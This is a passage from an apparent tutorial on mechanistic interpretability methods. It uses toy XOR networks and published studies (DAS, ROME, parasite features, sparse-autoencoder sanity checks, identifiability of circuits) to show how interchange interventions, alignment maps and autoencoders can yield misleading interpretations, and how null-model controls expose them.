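| h1 means at least one is on; h2 means both are on | 100% | 62.5% |
| h1 means only the first is on; h2 means only the second is on | 62.5% | 43.8% |

Interchange interventions can therefore rule out an interpretation that fits the network's input-output behaviour. All three algorithms give the right answer in all four cases, but the third does not describe how this network computes that answer.

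The lamp lights in the same way for an output of 1 or 2, so only the exact output can separate the first two interpretations. Moving h1's value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) gives an output of 2, while moving it from the run on (1, 0) gives 1. If h1 meant only "at least one", both sources should have had the same effect, so the result favours the view that h1 counts. The choice of output measure limits which meanings researchers can tell apart, and recording only whether a language model's top word changed can hide differences in the same way as the lamp.

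A perfect score also depends on which interventions researchers include. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that perfect IIA on all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm, but two algorithms pass that test here when the lamp is the measure. Another weakness is that the evidence for counting comes from the hidden state (2, 0), which the network never reaches on any of its four inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this general problem and distinguishes between departures from normal activity that are harmless and those that activate hidden pathways.

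The result can also change if we swap directions instead of neurons. For example, the two parts could be h1 − h2 and h2. To copy the first part from (1, 1) into (0, 0) without changing the second, we set h1 to 1 and leave h2 at 0. The output is then 1, the same as when the source is (1, 0). If the algorithm outputs A minus B, with true as 1 and false as 0, "at least one is on" now scores 100% even on the exact output. The network never computes h1 − h2 as a separate step, but it still passes the interchange intervention because the researcher computes h1 − h2 when extracting the value from one run and inserting it into the other.

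### Learning which directions to swap

The function that says which pattern of activity counts as which variable is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the choice of map is decisive. Their network computes AND from two inputs, but its hidden layer holds those inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

y = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The answer is "true" if y is above 0, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose we think h1 stands for the first input. Copying the value of h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should then change the answer to true, but y comes out at −0.26, which is false. If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates equal x1 and x2. Copying the first of these coordinates between the same two runs and rotating forward again gives y = 0.08, which is true, as the algorithm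 predicts. The network does represent the first input, but in the first rotated coordinate rather than in h1.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network, so Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
2. The algorithm supplies the correct answer for many swaps, each with a base input and one or more source inputs.
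3. For each swap, the method rotates the layer's activations, exchanges the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

In one test, on the task with two pairs of items, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the simple algorithm that checks each pair first. The best match among groups of neurons reached only 60% in a direct search and 73% for the neurons closest to the learned directions. These scores are probably somewhat too high because they come from the same examples used to learn the rotation. An algorithm whose only variable was the identity of the first item scored about 50% with the same method, so DAS did not give a high score to every algorithm tested.

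A second test shows that a variable with a perfect score can still have a misleading label. The test used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found an IIA of 100% for a variable meaning "the first word implies the second". Geiger and colleagues then searched within the directions DAS had found and could split them into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The directions that seemed to represent the relation between the words were storing the two words separately. In the pairs task, the same search found no such split, which is better evidence that the network represents the relation itself.

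Later versions leave fewer choices to the researcher. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions a variable occupies. The restriction to rotations matters more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without any restriction, almost any network can match any algorithm.

### Editing a fact

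Rewriting weights seems to test more directly where a model stores something. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to find the layers involved in recalling a fact, then edited the weights of one of those layers with a method called ROME. One such edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

ROME changes the matrix W that maps a layer's neuron activations into the residual stream. It adds the product of two vectors, W′ = W + abᵀ, so that the layer's output on activations x gains the term (b·x)a. The vector b determines which activations trigger the change, and a determines what the layer adds. ROME sets a and b so that the activations for "Eiffel Tower" produce a vector that leads the network to output "Rome", while the added term stays as small as possible on other text.

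A successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that ROME also worked in layers where the location experiments had indicated the fact was not stored, so those experiments didn't predict where editing would succeed.

The XOR network shows how this can happen. Suppose we want the lamp to light when both switches are on, without changing the other three cases. Deleting h2 changes only the answer for (1, 1), so h2 seems to be the place to edit, and changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 works. Raising h1's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.5 and leaving h2 alone also works, because an edit only has to be made somewhere that influences the answer. The output for (1, 1) is then 3 − 2 = 1, and the lamp still behaves correctly in the other cases.

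More recent edits, such as Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd", start from a decomposition of the weights and are more specific than an edit that merely produces the desired answer. To establish that the location mattered, researchers would also have to show that equally large edits elsewhere fail.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps along a learned direction can succeed in the same misleading way. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies a number x to its output:

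u1 = x, u2 = 0, u3 = x

y = 0·u1 + 2·u2 + 1·u3

Only u3 carries the signal. The output doesn't depend on u1, and u2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between u1 and u2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying u3 would give the same output, but this swap leaves u3 unchanged. The two inputs give different values of u1, and the swap adds part of that difference to u2, which activates it and changes the output.

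Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store, then the unfinished clause "John gave a bottle of milk to", which it should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a direction in those neurons that controls which name the model chooses, and compared it with one in the residual stream.

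The table gives two measures of a swap's effect. The first is the average percentage by which the swap reduces the right name's score advantage over the wrong name. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average after the swap. The second is how often the swap flips the model's prediction.

| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
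| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect in the neurons depends on variation that the next weights discard, and swapping the whole layer has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

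Makelov and colleagues also showed that swaps along one direction are approximately equivalent to ROME's edits. This suggests an explanation for Hase's result, which is that an edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer whether or not that layer stores the fact. When they approximated ROME's edits by a change along one direction and removed the part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights, the effect almost disappeared.

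In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They see nothing wrong with a direction if part of it has no effect through the next weights, since normal activity varies along that part too. They calculate that Makelov's test, applied to the three-unit network, would reject even u3, which actually carries the signal. When the part of u3's direction that doesn't affect the output is removed, swapping along the rest changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

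The calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than before, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which gives the full output of 5. But the suspect direction between u1 and u2 also gives 5 at length 1, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the two directions' roles. The evidence for dormant pathways therefore has to come from real models.

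In that case, the two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about which to use. Wu and colleagues think that flipping only 4% of predictions amounts to finding nothing. They point out that if a model gave the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowered it to 0.5025, the swap would remove about half the preference without changing the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several parts often contribute to the same task, and that three parts with an effect of this size would together flip the prediction. As with the lamp, the conclusion depends on how finely one measures the output.

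Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiments is stronger, because there Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction from each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and many directions could do that without being involved in recalling facts. Makelov and colleagues did test the directions for the sentences about Mary and John on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

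### Parasite features

The problem can also arise when neither direction is ignored or dormant. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that an alignment map can connect a direction that separates the inputs by one property to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

For a linear alignment map and a variable with one dimension, a swap changes the base activations to

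h′ = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))·w

The vector r reads the variable's value from each of the two runs, and w writes the difference between those values into the base run. If the map is a rotation, r and w are the same. A general linear map requires only that r·w = 1, so the two can point in quite different directions.

For example, let r read the radio neuron h3, and let w change h3 and h2 by equal amounts. Take an input with one switch on and the radio off. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 0) and the lamp is lit. Swapping in "radio on" changes them to (1, 1, 1), and y falls to −1, so the lamp goes out. Swapping "radio off" into a run with the radio on leaves the lamp lit. The alignment map is the only connection between the radio and the lamp, but the experiment makes it look as if the radio controls the lamp.

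Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens in real language models, with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activations, then applied another linear map to only two of the coordinates. The first test used a deliberately absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model, Pythia-1b, doesn't follow this rule, but the learned map made it look as if the subject's gender controlled the verb.

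The second test is more worrying because nobody would seriously propose the rule in the first, whereas this one uses a plausible algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so using a variable for whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry but 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping that variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible maps could, so someone who looked only at the score would conclude that they had found the carry.

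Three further results suggest otherwise:

- Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points.
- The same method could make the supposed carry variable change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% success for every amount. A real carry has no reason to add 3.
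- The inputs with and without a carry were separated along one direction, while the answer changed along another at right angles to it.

The second result is the most convincing. The first is less clear, because 98.8% is slightly outside the spread of the random deletions and a model can compensate for a deleted part. Still, the first result shows why ablation and interchange are useful together. A successful interchange shows that changing some dimensions is enough to produce an effect, while ablation tests whether the model's normal behavior depends on them.

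The problem also occurs outside grammar and arithmetic. In another experiment, researchers gave Llama reviews of films and meals, and trained a map to connect "film" with positive sentiment and "food" with negative. On new reviews, swapping the topic made the chosen sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other, although the adjectives hadn't changed.

Sutter and colleagues regard Makelov's dormant pathways as a special case. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction may legitimately include variation the next weights ignore, but that defence doesn't help here, because gender and verb number are unrelated in English grammar. The paper also proves that such maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Rotations are safer, but a similar theorem covers them under stricter conditions.

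Sutter and colleagues also tried their method on subject-verb agreement, where the variable is probably real. Before the intervention, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and a swap moved them from one region to the other. With the parasitic variables, both groups of inputs started in a region where the output didn't change, and only the intervention moved them out of it. Plotting where the inputs lie before an intervention is therefore a useful check. Failing it is evidence against the variable that the map found, but Llama could still represent the carry in a non-linear form that these maps can't detect.

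## Controls: does the method find meaning where there is none?

*Parasite Features* exposed its false carry variable through further tests on the same model. Researchers can also run a method on a network that can't contain what they are looking for, and see whether the method finds it anyway. Suppose we give the XOR network random weights and don't train it:

h1 = ReLU(0.8·x1 − 0.6·x2)

h2 = ReLU(0.7·x2 − 0.5·x1)

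y = 0.3·h1 − 0.4·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 |

The lamp never lights, because y never rises above 0.5. The description "the first input is on" still predicts exactly when h1 is active, and "the second input is on" does the same for h2, so both get a detection score of 100%. A linear probe can also read XOR from the hidden layer without error, because the sum 1.25·h1 + 1.43·h2 is 1 when one input is on, 0.54 when both are and 0 when neither is. The probe did no better on the original network, which does compute XOR.

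This untrained network is a null model, a network or method with the learned structure removed. It shows what score a method can get without that structure. If a method scores as high on the null model as on the trained network, its score is no evidence that training put the meaning there. The score is also no evidence that the trained network lacks the meaning, since the original network does compute XOR. One null model isn't enough, because random weights vary. For example, if the four incoming weights above were 0.8, −0.5, 0.9 and −0.3, no linear probe could get more than three of the four cases right.

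Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise the labels a probe has to learn. The controls below randomise the network or part of the method instead.

### An alignment map that fits any algorithm

Most researchers who use interchange interventions restrict the alignment map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task has some alignment map that gives it a perfect score on a network. The assumptions are:

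- *Inputs that fit in a list*: one could number the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- *No lost information*: different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- *Reachable outputs*: at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- *Enough room*: the network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
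- *Correct answers*: the network already solves the task.

The original XOR network doesn't meet the second assumption, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations. One candidate algorithm stores the first input in the hidden layer, then compares it with the second input to produce the output. Under any map, however complicated, the network matches this algorithm on at most 62.5% of swaps.

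A small change to the weights removes this protection:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1.5)

y = h1 − 2·h2

This network still computes XOR, but its hidden states for the four inputs are now all different: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5). One algorithm stores the first input and compares it with the second, and another stores the second and compares it with the first. If we swap any single neuron and judge by the lamp, each algorithm scores 62.5%. The construction in the proof raises both scores to 100%.

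1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The map replaces each hidden state with two coordinates, both equal to the input's number. One coordinate plays the part of the algorithm's variable and the other is spare.
2. A swap takes the variable's coordinate from the source and the spare one from the base. With (1, 1) as the source and (0, 1) as the base, the result is the mixture "4, 2", which no input produces by itself.
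3. The map therefore needs a hidden state for this mixture, and we can choose any that is not in use. By the first algorithm, the stored input is 1 and the base's second input is 1, so the answer should be 0. We choose (5, 3), where y is −1 and the lamp stays dark.
4. By the second algorithm, the stored input is 1 and the base's first input is 0, so the answer should be 1. In a map for this algorithm, we choose (5, 0) for the same mixture. There y is 5 and the lamp lights.
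5. Treat the other 11 mixtures in the same way, with a different hidden state for each.

The map works as a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes only the last step, from a hidden state to the lamp. Chalmers answered Putnam and Searle by requiring a separate part for each component of a computation, but that requirement doesn't help here because the map supplies the parts.

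Real networks may well meet the second assumption, even though ReLUs discard negative numbers. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights keeps all its inputs distinct with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

### What the maps could learn

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that gradient descent could find it or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues tested both in experiments with three kinds of map: the neurons as they are, rotations, and reversible neural networks of various sizes.

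The first task had two pairs of items, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. The algorithm based only on the first item's identity again scored about 50%, whichever kind of map the researchers used. When they trained a reversible network on 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those same swaps, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%. It could memorise the smaller set but not the larger one, so the low score is probably due to a lack of capacity.

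The algorithm that checks each pair was much easier to fit. When the map was a rotation, the algorithm's score dropped in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer holds the two comparisons there in a usable form. The drop disappeared when the map was a reversible network, so a conclusion about where a variable is located can depend on the map. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs.

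The results for language models were more extreme. The models came from Pythia, an open family published with copies from many stages of training. The task was to name the person who receives something, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With random weights, models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters matched the algorithm perfectly. An untrained model can't do this task at all, so the map must have supplied the solution. These models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

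In the same experiments, the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, and the different maps succeeded at different times.

| Alignment map | Match with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
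| Rotation | Nearly perfect only at the end of training |

We can learn about training from how complex a map needs to be, but not from the score of a complex map. As the model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough. Voita and Titov's measure for probes uses a similar idea, counting how hard a property is to read as well as how accurately the probe reads it. Even the scores from rotations aren't entirely reliable, because they were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

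Another test used one set of names to train the map and a different set to evaluate it, and the score was low. The map had learned something about particular names, although it had seemed to find a variable for word order.

### Whether limits on the map can be justified

If every algorithm fits a network under some map, a claim that the network follows one particular algorithm depends on which maps we allow. We need an independent reason for limiting the maps, because choosing a limit on the grounds that it gives the answer we expected would be circular.

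In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and defend the method. They point out that even a contrived map lets anyone who has it make the network behave as the algorithm predicts. When the network and the list of inputs are both fixed, they find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer. But researchers are almost never in that situation, because they have seen only a small sample of a network's behaviour, they may want to know how it would respond to further training, and most tasks have no complete list of inputs.

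Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who has learned the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child checks each pair and compares the results, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. A lookup table for shapes and faces has no entries for arrows, so it can't be used to predict how the child would do with them. They also cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variations on a task, such as a price in Turkish lira.

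Accurate prediction on new inputs is a good test for choosing between maps, because it doesn't assume anything about how networks store information. The complex map failed this test in the experiment with new names. But the new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones. The perfect scores on random Pythia models were meaningless even though they came from examples held back from training.

The architecture provides a separate reason to prefer linear maps, one that doesn't depend on which algorithm scores well. Every neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, so the next layer can undo a rotation just by having different weights. An eight-layer reversible network, by contrast, may do more computation on the activations than the rest of the model does. This doesn't prove that networks store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat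 sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. They know of no such variable in a pretrained language model, but a researcher who used only rotations would be unlikely to find one.

Neither reason gives an exact limit. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limit to differ between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. They lean towards linear maps but admit they can't justify this formally.

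Null models suggest a working rule that requires no theory, which is to reject any map flexible enough to succeed on an untrained network. For the 410-million-parameter model, the rule excludes the eight-layer map and allows rotations. It is only a minimum requirement, because *Parasite Features* used maps barely more flexible than rotations and still found a carry variable that the model didn't seem to use.

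### Descriptions of random transformers

Sparse autoencoders raise the same worry, because they are second networks with a great deal of freedom. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with four altered versions of each model:

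- *Fully re-randomised*: random values replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- *Re-randomised except for embeddings*: the same, but the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back keep their trained values.
- *Step 0*: the model's real starting weights, before any training.
- *Control*: the trained weights, but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs.

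The re-randomised versions are a stricter test than step 0 because training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern. On several measures, these versions were closer to the trained model than step 0 was.

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each latent and then took the fuzzing test on marked words. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This may be why Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that such scores differed between trained and random weights in a one-layer model. Autoencoders also extracted much more from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

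The control scores near chance even though it has all the trained weights, while a fully re-randomised model scores well. The fuzzing score therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the same word reliably produces similar activity, as it does in almost any network with fixed weights, trained or not.

A different measure did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a latent most, added up its activation on each distinct token, and calculated the entropy of these totals, which measures how widely the activation is spread across tokens. A latent that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low throughout in random models, so the random models' latents mostly detected one token or a few. Such latents are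 easy to describe correctly, which helps explain their good scores.

The control had the highest entropy of all because its latents had no stable connection to any token, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstract meaning. The trained models differ from the control in having latents that respond to many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure, not a direct test of abstraction.

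### Structure that comes from the text

The latents in a random transformer may not be meaningless, because text has structure that a random network could pass on. Heap and colleagues show how this could happen. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sum of the same features in new directions.

The triangle of features A, B and C is an example of this. An untrained matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 1) maps A's direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), B's to (1.74, 0.37) and C's to (−1.74, −1.37). If only one feature is on at a time, the new layer still contains three separate directions for an autoencoder to find, and the label "A is on" would be correct for one of them.

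This objection succeeds if a latent's content is the information it carries, because a latent that responds to "bank" carries information about "bank" even in an untrained network. The objection fails if content depends on use, because the later layers of a random network don't use that information for any task. Researchers who publish a list of latents usually mean to show what a model has learned, and the text's own structure isn't something the model learned.

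Some of the apparent features in a random transformer could come from the ReLUs or the architecture rather than the text. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless random numbers through a small random network, the outputs became nearly as easy to describe with a few latents as outputs from structured data. They leave open whether the text or the network matters more, and they don't deny that autoencoders find additional things in trained models.

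### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment. They kept a trained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and restricted the autoencoder, which had 73,728 latents. The decoder is the part that holds the dictionary's directions. The restricted versions were:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
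- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. It can turn by up to 37 degrees.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's directions stay random, and the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for one common design, with about 160 latents active at a time. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

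| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability with detection scores against random text, and report 0.87 for the best restricted autoencoder and 0.90 for a fully trained one. They conclude that the restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones, and that passing the standard tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

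The evidence supports the conclusion about the tests better than it supports the claim that the restricted versions "match" full training. The comparisons use whichever restricted version did best on each measure, and no single version did best on all of them. Across several models and layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

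The editing score of 0.73 also comes from a dictionary that is only partly random. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which is free to change in training. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a real feature much more closely than a random direction would. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free component to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. With a completely frozen decoder, it was 0.55.

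A score of 0.55 is close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. The measure averages how often the intended fact changes, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often the other facts stay the same, which would be 1. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, against 0.527 for a fully trained one. The small gap on that model suggests that the editing test was insensitive, rather than that random directions are good for editing.

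The interpretability result needs a similar qualification, because a latent's description is about when it is active. That depends on the encoder, which still learns when the decoder is soft-frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore a better null model for descriptions. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, but that is still many apparently meaningful latents for an encoder with random directions, so a single well-described latent proves little.

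### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and switched on about 20 at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

When all the features were equally common, three of four leading designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

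Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences under the frequencies used, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature. A researcher who saw only the 71% figure could not tell that the rare features were missing. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because on Gemma its restricted versions were again competitive with full training.

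### A control procedure

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three restricted autoencoders alongside any new design and comparing them with it on each measure. Their advice and the other experiments together suggest the following procedure for checking an interpretation.

1. Write down the claim and the measure that is supposed to support it. Work out what score guessing would get, or an intervention that does nothing.
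2. Randomise the network. Replace the weights in each matrix with random values of the same mean and variance, once with the trained embeddings and once without.
3. Randomise the method. Give a probe random labels, freeze a dictionary's encoder and decoder in turn, and ask an alignment map to fit an algorithm that the network can't be following.
4. Treat every version alike, with the same data, training time and describing model, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds.
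5. Test the interpretation on a new kind of input, such as names that the map has never seen.
6. Compare the scores measure by measure. If a null model does as well as the real network, simplify the method until the null model fails, and check whether the real network still passes.
7. If no simplification separates them, use a different measure.

The linear probe for XOR needs the last step because it scores 100% on both the original network and the untrained one. Deleting h2 distinguishes the two networks. The lamp then lights in the original network when both switches are on, but stays dark in the untrained network in all four cases.

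## Looking for rival interpretations that fit as well

Controls don't compare an interpretation with other interpretations of the same network. An interpretation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a given set of criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if data can determine its value. For example, the scale of h1's weights isn't identifiable from the XOR network's outputs.

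Whether only one interpretation fits also depends on the criteria. Both a count and "at least one is on" fit h1 when interchange interventions were judged by the lamp, but only the count fit when they were judged by the exact output.

Two interpretations that both pass don't necessarily conflict. "h1 counts the inputs that are on" and "h1 is above zero whenever at least one input is on" differ only in detail, because the first implies the second. The AND and OR readings of the electrical gate differ only in their labels. "This network counts its inputs" and "this network compares its inputs" do conflict, because they predict different outputs when someone changes a hidden neuron. A good way to tell whether two interpretations conflict is to look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

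### Listing every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux, François Portet and two colleagues trained networks on logic gates such as XOR and kept them small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if the two serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

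One search started from the network.

1. List the circuits, and run each one with everything else deleted. A circuit is perfect if it still gives every right answer.
2. Go through each perfect circuit layer by layer, and list every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that match their activations.

The other search started from the algorithm.

1. List the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT. There are 56 with up to three levels.
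2. Try to assign each formula's intermediate gates to groups of neurons, and keep the assignments with a perfect score on interchange interventions. Only minimal mappings count, which avoids counting variants of one mapping several times.

Their first example was an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. It had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 gate readings each, or 45,543 in total. For the other search, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm.

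When the researchers widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, and excluding networks in which the search found nothing, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

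Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of rival explanations, up to about four gates, probably because a network with more tasks has fewer unused neurons. Language models use their neurons for many tasks, so explanations of them might be less ambiguous than these counts suggest, but the experiment tested at most six gates.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers had 128 neurons each, but its last hidden layers had only three each, so the researchers could list the circuits in the last part. They found 3,209. Combining any of these with the complete early part gives a circuit for the whole classifier, so the whole classifier has at least that many.

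### Where so many rivals come from

One source is spare neurons. Suppose we add a copy of h1 to the XOR network and strengthen h2 to compensate:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = h1 + h3 − 4·h2

The outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the lamp is right in all four cases. It is still right if we delete either h3 or h1 alone. Even if we count only whole neurons, this network has three perfect circuits, whereas the original XOR network has one.

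Rival interpretations also arise from the rule that every neuron must be a two-valued gate. The activation of h1 can be 0, 1 or 2. If we cut that range between 0 and 1, h1 means "at least one input is on". If we cut it between 1 and 2, h1 means "both inputs are on". In the original network, the second cut fails because the output neuron would receive the same values for (0, 0) and (0, 1). In a bigger network, other neurons can carry the missing distinction, so both cuts work. The paper's appendix lists 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. Depending on where the cut falls, one neuron means "not both" in half of them and "neither" in the other half. A variable with three values would cover both readings.

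Some rivals are the same explanation with the labels swapped. In that second network, four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings. One is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons for the same distinctions, with 0 and 1 exchanged, and the other two formulas form a similar pair. The paper aimed to exclude trivial variations of this kind, but these four algorithms amount to two at most. The totals are therefore a poor estimate of how many explanations really conflict, though they are still good evidence that the tests are permissive.

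### Why the sparsest circuit doesn't win

Circuit size doesn't always decide between interpretations, though preferring the smallest circuit seems natural. In the network with the copied neuron, "h1 and h2" and "h3 and h2" are equally small. Sparsity also doesn't help to choose between different readings of one circuit. The circuit with 24 readings was among the twelve sparsest in its network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also asks whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

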